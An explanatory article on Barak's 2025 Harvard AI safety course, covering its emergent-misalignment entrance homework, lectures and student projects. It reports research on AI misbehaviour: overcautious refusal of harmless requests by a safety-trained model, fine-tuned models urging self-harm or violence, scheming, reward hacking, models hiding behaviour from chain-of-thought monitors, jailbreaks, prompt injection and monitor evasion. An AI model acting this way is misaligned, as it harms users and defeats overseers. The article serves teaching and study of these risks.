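# Boaz Barak's Harvard course on AI safety, CS 2881r (2025)

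## What the course was for and how students got in

CS 2881r was a graduate course on AI safety and alignment at Harvard. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, taught it in autumn 2025 with four teaching fellows: Natalie Abreu, Sunny Qin, Hanlin Zhang and Roy Rinberg, the head teaching fellow. Rinberg has called it Harvard's first AI safety course. It was a research seminar that met weekly for just under three hours. Students read recent papers, heard lectures and repeated published experiments. Barak also works on OpenAI's alignment team, which he disclosed to students as a potential conflict of interest.

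AI safety here means work on preventing harm from AI systems, whether from malfunction, misuse, pursuit of wrong goals or effects on society. Alignment is the narrower task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals and follow the rules its makers intend. Most of the course dealt with language models, which are programs that learn from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and write by making such predictions over and over. After this first stage of training, called pre-training, a model can continue almost any kind of text but has no settled character. In *Thoughts on AI safety* (2023), Barak described such a model as imitating "all of humanity" rather than any one person.

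Developers then give the model a role through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, and through related methods that reward good answers. This stage uses far less data than pre-training. Barak's 2023 figures for one Anthropic model were about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of pre-training text and about 100,000 human judgements afterwards. A little data at the end can therefore change a model's behaviour a great deal, for better or worse, and the course's entrance exercise was based on this effect.

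Harvard's course page, *CS 2881R* (2025), listed the expected preparation as proofs, probability, information theory, an undergraduate course in machine learning, and enough Python to train a basic neural network. Students who had finished the course disagreed about how much of this they had needed. In the official student evaluation (Harvard, 2025), one said students needed strong programming and mathematics "to truly understand the readings", while another said the course "doesn't use any real math". A final-year undergraduate thought some Python was enough, since Barak encouraged students to use AI tools in their work.

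### From one lecture to a course

Barak had earlier taught a Harvard course on the theory of neural networks, *CS229br Foundations of Deep Learning*, also called "Topics in the Foundations of Machine Learning". In spring 2023 he devoted one three-hour lecture of that course to AI safety. The new course had a similar official title, "Topics in Foundations of ML: AI Alignment and Safety".

In July 2025 he asked readers online what a full course should contain. His *Call for suggestions* listed aims he called "somewhat conflicting". He wanted to cover every way AI could go wrong, from bias and malfunction to arms races and loss of control, along with policy, forecasting, and lessons from aviation, drug safety and nuclear arms control. He also intended 80% of the course to be technical, with research papers and hands-on projects, because he gets "antsy" without mathematics and code. Thirteen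 meetings were hardly enough to cover all of this. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, written during the term, he was still unsure of the balance and worried that students learn less when lectures turn "philosophical".

In reply, a researcher at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, urged Barak to spend much of the course on scheming, where a model hides its real aims from the people training it. Barak agreed that he wanted to discuss why a model might behave differently in training, in testing and in use. Others proposed the speed at which AI might start improving itself, the scenario *AI 2027*, and a study that measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can finish. All three subjects appeared in the course, though Barak may have planned them anyway. One commenter suggested that students write a safety case,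 a structured argument with evidence that a given system is safe to use. Another wanted theoretical work on how a weaker agent can trust a stronger one. That question is close to Barak's field, computational complexity, but he declined because he planned to keep the course "very empirical".

By the time Barak wrote *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, the introductory post for applicants, he had settled on two themes. One was measurement. He argued that once AI researchers can measure an objective, they usually find a way to improve on it, so finding the measure is very important. Safety is hard to measure because the worst case may matter more than the average, people and several AI systems may interact, and behaviour such as cheating is hard to define.

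The other theme was scale. AI systems keep growing in data, computing power, ability and reach, so any account of their current dangers soon goes out of date. Barak therefore asked of every risk and every remedy whether it gets better or worse as systems grow. He had raised an early version of this question in his 2023 lecture. For instance, a more capable model helps hackers find more software flaws, but it also helps companies find and patch them, and it is not obvious which side gains more. The question is useful because a remedy that works on a small model may fail on a large one, while a small model's fault may fade without a remedy as models grow.

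### The views Barak brought with him

Barak pointed applicants to two essays he had published earlier that year, and both influenced the syllabus. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he argued that alignment should aim at "robust reasonable compliance" rather than at an AI that loves humanity. A compliant AI would follow a detailed written specification to the letter where the text is clear, and do what ordinary people find reasonable where it is not. It would appeal to higher values only to fill gaps. He based this approach on the law, which relies on long rulebooks and courts instead of a single moral principle. He accepted the drawback that no such AI would act like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disregarded a nuclear alarm in 1983. The course accordingly spent one week on model specifications, which are developers' written statements of how their models should behave, and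 the next on content policies. It also spent a week on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, although Barak considered it neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment.

The other essay, *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), supposed that developers succeed in building AI that obeys the intent of its instructions and reports honestly on what it does. Barak listed what could still go wrong, including an arms race, a surveillance state, and social upheaval if more people lose than gain at first. He also noted that perfect obedience is itself a danger when a government gives the orders. These worries explain why a mostly technical course had sessions on economics and on military and surveillance uses of AI.

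He taught compliance as one of several possible definitions. Jay Chooi, Natalia Siwek and Atticus Wang's notes on the first lecture, *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, list three approaches: abstract principles like Asimov's laws of robotics, training in good character, and written specifications.

### Homework zero

Barak capped the class to keep discussion workable and limit computing costs. Anyone from Harvard or MIT who wanted a place filled in an interest form and then received access to a repository with code and instructions. The task, homework zero, was to repeat a published experiment to see whether its result held. It was due at 11:59 pm on 4 August 2025, a month before the first lecture. Barak offered to reimburse up to $40 of computing costs and warned that a submission did not guarantee a place. He later pointed the public to the assignment too, in *CS 2881* (2025).

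The experiment concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data behaves harmfully across many topics. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in early 2025, and *Nature* published a version in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on code with security holes, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that some of the answers told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money or advocated the eradication of humanity. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence, with the coherence threshold meant to exclude gibberish. A comparison model that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned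 on secure code did not show the effect.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives two rates from the original paper for how often this happened. The rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate, and it is still remarkable for a model whose new training data contained only code.

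Few applicants could have afforded to experiment on a model as large as GPT-4o, which one outside estimate puts at about 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Homework zero therefore followed a later paper by Edward Turner and colleagues, who built "model organisms" of emergent misalignment, small models with a deliberate fault that researchers can study cheaply. Some had only half a billion parameters. Turner and colleagues trained on harmful advice, such as risky financial tips, instead of insecure code. They left the original model unchanged and trained only an adapter, a small set of extra numbers added to it. If W is one of the model's tables of numbers, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows, and r is the adapter's rank. A rank-1 adapter for a 1,000 by 1,000 table has 2,000 numbers to train instead of a million. Turner and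 colleagues found that rank 1, the smallest possible, could be enough to produce emergent misalignment.

An experiment of this kind has four steps:

1. Take a small, ready-made chat model.
2. Fine-tune it, through an adapter, on bad advice in one field.
3. Ask the original and the altered model questions from outside that field.
4. Have a judge model score both sets of answers for alignment and coherence, and compare.

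Each step can introduce error. A model that has only become worse at writing can look misaligned, and the result may change with the choice of questions or judge.

Later research has confirmed both the effect and the need for care. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o, where deceptive answers rose by 23 percentage points. They then ran 12 models with freely available weights twice each, from different random starting points. Only two, both above 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges that limit and cites another replication, in which the rate stayed well under 1%. An applicant who had repeated the code experiment on a tiny model would probably have found no effect.

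Fine-tuning on bad advice causes broad misalignment far more reliably than fine-tuning on insecure code. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 scored worse on their alignment test. This is partly unsurprising, because the test asks about safety and harm, which is close to what the training data taught. With insecure code, the models mostly learned the task before the wider damage appeared, and in five of seven cases stopping training early avoided the damage while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. Stopping early never achieved this with medical advice.

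Domingues and colleagues compared eight models across 13 datasets. They measured the rise in bad behaviour as a share of the largest possible rise, (r′ − r)/(1 − r), where r and r′ are the rates before and after fine-tuning. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for one Mistral model to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, although the adapter may have had little effect on Qwen because of that model's unusual design. The two newest models scored lowest. Size made no clear difference, which seems to contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, but the largest model in this comparison had 70 billion parameters and the consistent cases in the code experiments were all far bigger. Domingues and colleagues also found that two models with the same overall rate could differ widely in what they did wrong, especially in how much they deceived. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises a more basic problem, because differences in the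 length of the training answers explained much of one pattern that its experiments had first produced.

Nobody has settled why narrow training spreads in this way. A leading explanation is that pre-training leaves a model with many personas, some of them villains, and that bad data strengthens the villains. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* by raising or lowering internal features that correspond to such personas. Raising them in well-behaved models produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and lowering them returned misaligned models nearly to normal. This is good evidence that the features can drive the behaviour. In rival explanations, the cause is the intent that the data implies or the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues regard the question as open because each explanation rests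 on different models and data.

### Who got in

The interest form drew 274 responses. The class had 65 students by Harvard's evaluation and 69 by Rinberg's count, or about one for every four forms. The form takes minutes and homework zero takes much longer, so some of the 274 presumably never submitted the homework, and the ratio is not an acceptance rate. The staff chose students based on their homework score, interest and background.

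Using homework zero as a filter favours people who can already run an experiment and are willing to spend part of their summer on an ungraded task. It tests the practical half of the prerequisites but barely tests proofs or information theory. When asked afterwards what preparation the course needed, one student named the ability to fine-tune models and some idea of how to run experiments on them, which is nearly what homework zero required. The filter is less suited to a course that was also meant to discuss economics, law and war, because a strong student of any of those subjects who cannot program would struggle to pass it. Homework zero may also have given students the wrong expectations. One student who enjoyed it was then surprised, as were some classmates, by how much of the course was reading.

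Rinberg doubts that the course would have gone as well with undergraduates. The staff played down grades and often gave loose guidance for projects, so they depended on students who wanted to learn and would read unclear instructions in good faith. But Chooi and Wang took the course as final-year undergraduates and Siwek as a third-year, after passing the same selection as the graduate students. Their presence suggests that motivation mattered more than degree level, and that an undergraduate version would be riskier without an entrance task.

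## Weekly readings, lectures and student experiments

The class met on Thursday afternoons from 4 September 2025. Harvard's public schedule lists 13 sessions.

| Date | Topic | Guest speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Sept | Introduction | None |
| 11 Sept | Modern training of language models | None |
| 18 Sept | Adversarial robustness, jailbreaks, prompt injection, security | Nicholas Carlini, Keri Warr (Anthropic) |
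| 25 Sept | Model specifications and compliance | None |
| 2 Oct | Content policies | Ziad Reslan (OpenAI) |
| 9 Oct | Recursive self-improvement | None listed |
| 16 Oct | Capabilities vs. safety | None listed |
| 23 Oct | Scheming, reward hacking, deception | Buck Shlegeris (Redwood Research), Marius Hobbhahn (Apollo Research) |
| 30 Oct | Economic impacts | Ronnie Chatterji (OpenAI) |
| 6 Nov | Interpretability | Neel Nanda (Google DeepMind), Jack Lindsey (Anthropic), Bowen Baker, Leo Gao (OpenAI) |
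| 13 Nov | Emotional reliance and persuasion | None listed |
| 20 Nov | Military and surveillance uses | None listed |
| 4 Dec | Possible futures of AI, student projects | None |

The schedule is partly a plan, but other sources support some of its entries. An index of course posts on the forum LessWrong lists student notes or experiments from eight of these sessions, and student evaluations mention Nanda and Lindsey. The entries for 16 October and for 13 and 20 November are less certain. For example, "Emotional Reliance and Persuasion" has subheadings on regulation and audits, which look like leftovers from an earlier plan. In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, Rinberg dates the final poster session to 10 December. The schedule omits Joel Becker of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, although Barak had named him as a confirmed speaker and a student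 later listed METR among the guests' employers.

Some of this looseness was deliberate. One student praised Barak for assigning papers published that same week, while another complained that he changed topics and readings with less than a week's notice.

### One week, from reading to public notes

For the 11 September session on how developers train language models, students had five papers to read in advance, including OpenAI's 2022 paper on learning from human feedback and DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Students read in Perusall, a website where readers comment on a shared text and reply to one another. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Barak wrote that he learned from the comments what students found confusing or doubtful, which helped him prepare later lectures. Many students, but not all, left substantive comments. Rinberg described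 the reading as "lightly enforced" and would enforce it slightly more next time. Most students who mentioned Perusall in Harvard's evaluation liked it, but one warned that 150 or more pages of reading made people skim, and asked for excerpts.

Each class lasted 2 hours and 45 minutes and usually combined a lecture, discussion and a student experiment. Justin Chen's *Modern LLM Training* (2025) summarised one week's lecture. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give a model a prompt with an ideal answer and train it to reproduce that answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from people, from a second model that imitates their judgements, or from an automatic check of whether code or a calculation is correct. Automatic checks allow training on a much larger scale, but they exist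 only for subjects such as mathematics and programming.

Chen also noted a danger in scoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If developers penalise reasoning that reveals bad behaviour, the model may learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. Safety teams at the large companies have therefore tended to use the chain of thought only for monitoring, not for training.

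Barak worked through the mathematics of reinforcement learning in class. The student experiment he had planned for the week would have applied it to a small problem, which was to find the best prompt opening of the form "You are X", where X is one of 10,000 notable people. Each name i has an adjustable number θᵢ, called a logit. The probability of choosing that name is given by the softmax formula:

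P(i) = exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)

The aim is to raise the expected score, J = Σᵢ P(i)R(i), where R(i) is the score the model earns with name i. Since the gradient of P(i) equals P(i) times the gradient of log P(i), the gradient of J is the average of R(i)∇log P(i) over names drawn from P. A program can therefore draw one name, observe its score and take a useful step without trying all the others. With softmax probabilities, this policy-gradient step changes every logit j as follows:

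θⱼ ← θⱼ + η · A · (1[j = i] − P(j))

In this formula, i is the name drawn, η is the learning rate, and 1[j = i] is 1 for the drawn name and 0 for the rest. A is the advantage, which is the score minus a baseline such as the average score. Subtracting a baseline reduces noise in the steps without changing their average direction.

Suppose there are three equally likely names, the learning rate is 0.3 and the advantage is 1. The drawn name's logit rises by 0.3 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.2, and each of the others falls by 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1. The drawn name's probability goes from 0.33 to e^0.2 / (e^0.2 + 2e^−0.1), or about 0.40. With 10,000 equally likely names, the same step would raise the drawn name's probability only from 0.0001 to about 0.000135. Trying every name once would take at least 10,000 draws.

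Anastasia Ahani, Henry Huang and Atticus Wang ran a more modest experiment, described in *Optimizing Prompts with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They used smaller pools of names, with 25 in one test, and told the model to answer "as if you were" the person. They also replaced the policy gradient with an upper-confidence-bound algorithm. Such algorithms track each option's average score, add a bonus for options they have rarely tried, and favour the highest total.

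The choice of person made no meaningful difference to GPT-4o's accuracy on school mathematics problems. It could solve them playing either Alan Turing or Beyoncé, though Turing often won because the scoring favoured his precise style. The students then told the model to use only what the person would know, and asked it about music theory, tennis or physics. Albert Einstein could answer most questions in all three fields. Mozart became the least likely choice for music theory because the model filled his answers with old-fashioned speech and reminiscences, which the scoring penalised. In a third test, on common misconceptions and human preferences, the score did not rise during training. The winners also varied with the size of the model. Einstein came first on misconceptions for two models. For the largest model, Buddha came first on misconceptions and Genghis Khan on preferences.

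The students concluded that their setup was not sensitive enough to differences between prompts, and blamed noise from drawing a new random question each turn. They did find that the best character descriptions, such as "a first-principles thinker", improved scores on separate questions about misconceptions. The Mozart result may be more instructive, because the algorithm worked as designed but selected for the wrong thing, since the score rewarded a plain style along with musical knowledge. This is a small example of the measurement problem, a theme of Barak's course.

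After class, a group of students wrote up the lecture for the public, and the students who ran the experiment published their own account. Chen's notes appeared on 26 September and the account of the prompt experiment on 1 October. Barak posted the videos and wrote in *boazbarak's Shortform* that he was learning a lot from the students' experiments. He has continued the public notes in this autumn's course (Barak, 2026).

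### What other students tested

The experiments were optional and ungraded. Groups of about four students usually presented for 15 minutes, and Barak was pleased with how much they managed. He also wanted them to present failures, since researchers usually hear only about finished work. Rinberg thought the experiments were the part of the course most in need of more structure. The presentations took a lot of work, but students earned no credit for them and had little guidance on what the staff expected.

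Valerio Pepe presented the first student experiment on 4 September and described it in *Some Generalizations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Pepe tried the reverse of homework zero, testing whether training a model on good data about one subject improves its answers on another. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions on bioethics, which Pepe expanded to 6,000 by having it vary details such as ages and treatments. GPT-4o then answered them using four standard principles of bioethics. Pepe fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on these answers and tested it on environmental policy, with GPT-4o as judge. The average alignment score rose from 77.6 to 82.4 out of 100, and the coherence score from 81.8 to 84.9. An earlier attempt with about 600 questions had failed.

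GPT-4o wrote the training answers and also judged the results, so the small model may have scored better partly because it had picked up the judge's style. Pepe considered whether the judge's quirks explained the gain, and compared sample answers himself. He preferred the new model's answer about fishing quotas because the original model's answer listed the same point as both an advantage and a drawback. His confidence intervals came from repeating each judgement ten times, so they do not measure how much the result would vary if he retrained the model.

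His other experiment used ordinary questions and answers that were neither obviously good nor obviously bad. Training the model on its own answers improved its alignment and coherence, while training on answers from larger models left alignment about the same and reduced coherence. Some classmates were surprised, since models can deteriorate when they train on their own output for too long. Pepe guessed that his training was short enough to reinforce the model's existing behavior without damaging it. The drop in coherence after training on larger models' answers is hard to reconcile with his bioethics result, where answers written by GPT-4o made the same small model more coherent. The range of subjects or the choice of test questions might explain the difference, but the experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

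The class on 25 September covered model specifications. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) aims to give users as much freedom as is safe, minimise harm and choose sensible defaults. It separates fixed rules from defaults that users or application developers may change. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company explains that it does not want a model to pursue the benefit of humanity on its own initiative. The model should follow a chain of command made up of the specification and any applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Otherwise, the company argues, it would have to decide moral questions for society on a very broad scale. This is close to Barak's preference for compliance over an AI that acts on its own view of the good.

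Students then wrote their own specifications in groups. The exercise took much longer than Barak had planned, so he postponed the student experiment and moved material on catastrophic risks to 16 October. Barak, who also worked at OpenAI, found the discussion "fascinating" and thought it might inform his ideas for future changes to the model specification.

The experiment for that topic compared two ways of getting a model to follow such rules. A developer can place instructions before the conversation, called a system prompt, or change the model itself through post-training. *Can We Prompt Our Way to Safety?* (2025) tested a DeepSeek model with little safety training and a related model, RealSafe, with a lot of it. The student wrote a few sentences of general guidance, a list of eight principles and a set of about 30 rules, then ran both models with every combination of these and with no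 system prompt. Each run had 400 requests, half harmful and half harmless but suspicious-looking, plus 100 general knowledge and reasoning questions. The harmless requests were needed because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful ones.

Every system prompt made the DeepSeek model refuse far more harmful requests. With suitable prompts, it came within 5% of RealSafe's refusal rate and refused harmless requests two to ten times less often than RealSafe did. This comparison partly reflects RealSafe's overcaution, since it refused 98–100% of the most difficult harmless requests. Neither principles nor rules were clearly better. When the student tried GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best style of prompt varied by model.

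The two models also had different architectures, and a limit on answer length often cut the DeepSeek model off before it finished, which made its scores on the general questions look worse. The student ran each condition three times and did no significance tests. The test used direct requests, so it didn't cover a case that safety training is meant for, in which a determined user tries to override the system prompt with later instructions. The student therefore suggested combining the two methods, with training as a baseline and prompts to adjust it for particular uses.

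On 18 September, Carlini and Warr joined by video to discuss jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. The session drew on older problems in software security and on the principle of defence in depth, using several layers of protection in case one fails. It also covered how companies protect a model's parameters from theft. On 23 October, Shlegeris and Hobbhahn taught the session on scheming, in which a model deliberately deceives, and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. That week's student experiment examined whether AI agents under pressure would cheat rather than fail.

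### Breadth, philosophy and guests

Barak called the course a "tasting menu". He knew that many of its topics deserved their own courses, but was not sure he wanted to change the format. Some students praised the range, while others wanted more depth, including one who wanted the technical content of week 2 expanded. Several found the sessions on society speculative.

Barak relied on experiments and projects to give students practical experience and keep the course from becoming too philosophical, because weekly homework was hard to fit into a course this broad. Each week, though, only one group ran an experiment and everyone else listened. Even if four new students had presented at each of the 13 sessions, only 52 of the roughly 69 students would have had a turn.

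Accounts differ on how many of the lectures Barak gave himself. In late September he wrote that he was giving most of them, which was true then, since only one of the first four had guests. Rinberg wrote after the term that most lectures "relied heavily" on guests. The schedule names guests for five sessions but omits at least one, Becker. Barak wanted each session to build on what students already knew, rather than a series of visitors giving "canned talks". Many students considered the guests the best part of the course. One thought Barak seemed "checked-out" in the second half and often let the guests "run the show".

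Some guests spoke by video. Barak had feared that these talks would work poorly, but found that they stayed interactive when the students sat together and he carried a microphone to whoever had a question. Remote talks make the format easier to copy at a university far from the AI companies. Rinberg also thought a similar course could work well with less famous speakers.

### Teaching AI safety from inside OpenAI

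The choice of guests also affected Barak's conflict of interest. On the course page, he invited students with concerns about his OpenAI job to contact him, the other staff or the school's administration. He encouraged students to use several companies' models and said he would consider it a great success if graduates worked in AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors.

Barak had disclosed his conflict of interest, but he wrote during the term that he was "not yet sure" how well he was handling it. OpenAI speakers were easier for him to get, and he knew OpenAI's methods best. Aaron Scher, a commenter, was surprised that he had difficulty getting other speakers and suggested writing to people he didn't know, since people in the field often say yes. Barak replied that seven speakers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR, Redwood and Apollo had confirmed.

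Counting Becker, eight of the 11 known guests worked for companies that build the most advanced models: four at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind. The only listed guests on content policies and economics came from OpenAI, though students might especially want to hear from someone outside the industry on those subjects. Barak had also written a paper on scheming with researchers at Apollo, so Apollo was not entirely separate from his work.

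After the term, readers of Rinberg's account debated the connection to OpenAI. One objected that OpenAI openly wants to develop AI capable of improving itself, called this extremely dangerous, and feared that courses like Barak's would brush such concerns aside. The course did spend a session on self-improvement, with readings on whether it could lead to an "intelligence explosion", but the reading list mostly covered how fast that might happen rather than whether a company should attempt it. Another commenter thought the connection acceptable if the instructor made clear that many reasonable people consider the AI companies highly irresponsible. A further worry was that people who take the dangers most seriously rarely get to teach such courses.

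The harshest criticism came from a student who wrote in the evaluation that the course took industry safety work "as gospel". This student wanted much more debate among the whole class and more encouragement to question guests. The room's group tables made it hard to see everyone, and the student thought putting almost every meeting on YouTube was a way to keep discussion from becoming controversial. The student also asked why the class never debated the climate impact of language models, although Barak often mentioned critics he partly disagreed with. The recording policy let outside speakers ask not to be recorded but had no similar provision for students.

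Other students' answers offer little evidence that people were afraid to speak. When asked whether they felt comfortable expressing views on controversial topics, 27 of 29 agreed and two disagreed, for a mean of 4.52 out of 5. Barak scored 4.59 for encouraging participation, based on 27 answers. However, students can feel free to disagree and still have little time or reason to do so. In a separate anonymous survey with 21 responses, Rinberg found a "reasonably strong desire" for more time to question speakers and challenge contested claims, while only a few students thought that recording had dampened discussion. The shortage of time for debate was therefore a more common complaint than the recording.

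## Replicating papers and producing new research

Students were graded on a mini-project in the middle of the term and a final project at the end. Barak had not settled either one when the course began, and Harvard's course page listed the assignments as still to be determined.

For the mini-project, each group repeated one of five papers that the staff suggested and added a small extension, such as testing whether different prompts changed the result or whether it held for another model or dataset. This was much like homework zero, but students chose the paper and could add a question of their own. Barak reimbursed about $50 of computing costs per group. The mini-project also let students try out partners before the longer final project. One student remembered it taking place around midterms and another around Thanksgiving, when the final projects were already under way.

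### The final project

Work on the final projects began in early November. About two weeks later, each group had to meet a teaching fellow and write a one-page proposal that the rest of the class could read. The final paper, due on 3 December, was 5 to 10 pages in the style of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. A week later the students brought printed posters to class. Barak offered about $500 per project for computing, though most groups used much less. Rinberg counted about 23 projects, so the full allowance would have cost about $11,500.

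Most groups chose to meet Rinberg, who kept the meetings to 30 minutes. In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*, he judged the format a success because students came prepared and a teaching fellow who knew the subject could quickly see how a group was doing. Few students seemed to read one another's shared proposals, which were useful mainly because students had to write down a plan.

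Students could choose a self-contained or an open-ended project. Self-contained projects were larger versions of the mini-project and repeated a known result with some changes. Open-ended projects were meant to start longer research, and the staff put more weight on their literature review, test design and "theory of change", an explanation of how the research could make AI safer. The two kinds overlapped in practice. One of Rinberg's examples of open-ended work, a study of chatbots and delusions, began by repeating someone else's experiment.

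### Grading work that AI can do

Rinberg wanted assignments that were hard to do and easy to check. Recreating a paper's main figure fits well because students have to get the data, model and code to work together, while a grader can compare the new figure with the published one.

AI coding tools make the first half of the principle harder to satisfy. Barak encouraged students to use these tools, and according to Harvard's course page, they could expect more ambitious assignments as a result. When a paper's code is public, an AI agent may be able to rerun it with little help. Rinberg saw the extension as essential because it required students to do more than run Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on an existing code base. He thought requiring an extension was adequate in 2025, but that AI might later make extensions too easy as well.

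An extension is also harder to grade because there is no published figure to compare it with. A course that relies more on extensions to keep assignments difficult therefore needs more staff time for grading. Meetings and poster sessions can help, because students have to explain their choices in person.

### What the students studied

Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025) lists 19 of the projects:

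| Subject | Projects | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Traits acquired in fine-tuning | 4 | Subliminal learning, persona vectors, predicting personality changes, emotional personas |
| Reasoning and self-knowledge | 4 | Reliability of chains of thought (two projects), effects of longer reasoning, introspection |
| False or harmful content | 4 | Invented case law, hallucination, misinformation, users' delusions |
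| Attacks and evasion of monitors | 3 | Weaknesses in safety training and monitoring |
| Identifying models | 2 | Model fingerprinting |
| Other | 2 | An alternative to reinforcement learning, moral choices |

About five projects came from a long list of ideas that Rinberg had collected, partly from other researchers. He noticed that students preferred "flashy" topics from class, especially persona vectors (directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery). The three projects on attacks and evasion found weaknesses in the safeguards of openly available models.

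Two groups tried to identify a model from its answers alone, an idea Rinberg had suggested. One trained a classifier on the meaning of answers to 4,410 prompts, and it picked the right model out of seven 89% of the time. The other group's method generated new questions as it went, so that nobody could train a model to recognise them in advance. It was right at least 90% of the time, but that is less impressive than the 89% because it only had to distinguish GPT-4.1 from a much smaller Llama model, and a random guess between two models is right half the time.

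In *Sure, I Can Draft a Complaint! LLM Hallucination in Pro Se Litigation*, Murphy, a Harvard law student, studied what happens when people without a lawyer ask a model to draft a complaint, the document that opens a civil lawsuit. Murphy chose three types of claim under Massachusetts law: a tenant suing a landlord, a parent seeking to change a custody order, and an injured person alleging negligence. Each type had ten stories, and each story had ten sets of names and other details. Five OpenAI models each drafted a complaint for every combination, 1,500 in total.

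A program then looked up the cited cases in CourtListener, a free database. The rate of invented cases ranged from 5.6% for GPT-5.1 to over 30% for the worst model. Even at the lowest rate, a complaint with ten citations would have a 44% chance of containing at least one invented case, if errors are independent (1 − 0.944¹⁰). Some of the cases counted as invented may be real but missing from the database, so the true rates could be lower.

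Murphy also had GPT-5-mini judge whether the real cases supported the sentences that cited them. By this measure, GPT-5.1 misstated 50–78% of these cases, depending on the type of claim. Murphy found the results suspicious and discovered that GPT-5-mini was sometimes too strict, but other errors were genuine. For example, one complaint sought a change to a custody order and cited a case in which the court had expressly declined to consider such a change. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* later found that free and low-cost models are probably not getting better at avoiding legal hallucinations. People who can't afford a lawyer are most likely to use these models.

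*AI-induced psychosis*, by Chung, Liu and colleagues, repeated Tim Hua's investigation of whether chatbots reinforce delusions. Grok-3 played nine users with delusions in 12-turn conversations with each of four other models, and GPT-4o rated how far each reply confirmed the delusion. All four models confirmed delusions to some extent, but Kimi-K2 did so the least.

The students then tried three remedies on GPT-4o. Periodic reality checks, which they called grounding, reduced the average rating from 1.95 to 1.04 (47%). Therapist-style instructions reduced it by 29%. Combining both with summaries of the user's beliefs reduced it by 39%, less than grounding alone.

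The 47% is a fall in the average rating, not in the number of delusions confirmed. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. The students' poster labels the scale 1 to 5, but on that scale an average of 1.04 would require nearly every rating to be exactly 1, which is incompatible with the reported standard deviation of 1.13. The scale probably started at 0. GPT-4o also rated its own replies in this part of the study, and the students proposed having clinicians evaluate them in future.

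In one example of subliminal learning, a model that likes owls writes lists of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on those lists comes to like owls too. In *Mechanisms of Subliminal Learning*, Boonbandansook, Chooi and colleagues looked for the cause. One theory is that certain numbers and animals are entangled inside a model, so making one more likely also makes the other more likely. When the students told a model to love an entangled number, the probability that it named the linked animal as its favourite rose from 1% to 93%. The probability reached 75% when they wrote the number in Roman numerals, 71% in Chinese numerals and 34% in Thai numerals.

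The students also found that training an adapter on one part of the model's first layer was enough to pass on a trait. Persona vectors did not reveal the hidden trait, since numbers linked to dolphins looked the same as neutral ones. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* supports the finding about early layers but not the entanglement theory. It traces most of the effect to rare points in the text where models with different traits would have written different words. Researchers disagree about whether the effect depends on adapters. Some found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model, while *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* reports that it can occur with adapters of any size under the right settings.

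### Testing a published result on introspection

Rinberg came away from the course with a clearer idea of what universities can contribute to AI safety. Many papers in the field read like "we tried a thing and it worked", and academics can investigate when such results don't hold and what conditions the papers leave out. In the introspection project, for example, the students reproduced a result, but further testing undermined part of it.

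Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, one of the course's guest speakers, had reported in 2025 that Claude models could sometimes detect changes to their own internal activity. The experiment uses activation steering. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text, layer by layer. A researcher finds a pattern of activations, v, that corresponds to a concept. For betrayal, this can mean comparing the model's activations on sentences about broken trust with those on sentences about trust kept. The researcher then adds the pattern to the activations h at one layer:

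h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the injection. The model is then asked whether it notices an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

The students repeated this with Llama-3.1-8B, a freely available model with eight billion parameters. According to Harvard's project list, the model named the injected concept 20% of the time, but the result was fragile and changed with the prompt. It was better at classifying an injection's strength, with up to 70% accuracy.

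A preprint from March 2026, apparently a later version of the same project, added an important control. Steering might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to anything, in which case a "yes" would not show that it had noticed the injection. The researchers therefore injected concepts while asking questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether the Earth is flat. They measured the model's preference for "yes" as the difference between two logits:

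ΔL = logit(yes) − logit(no)

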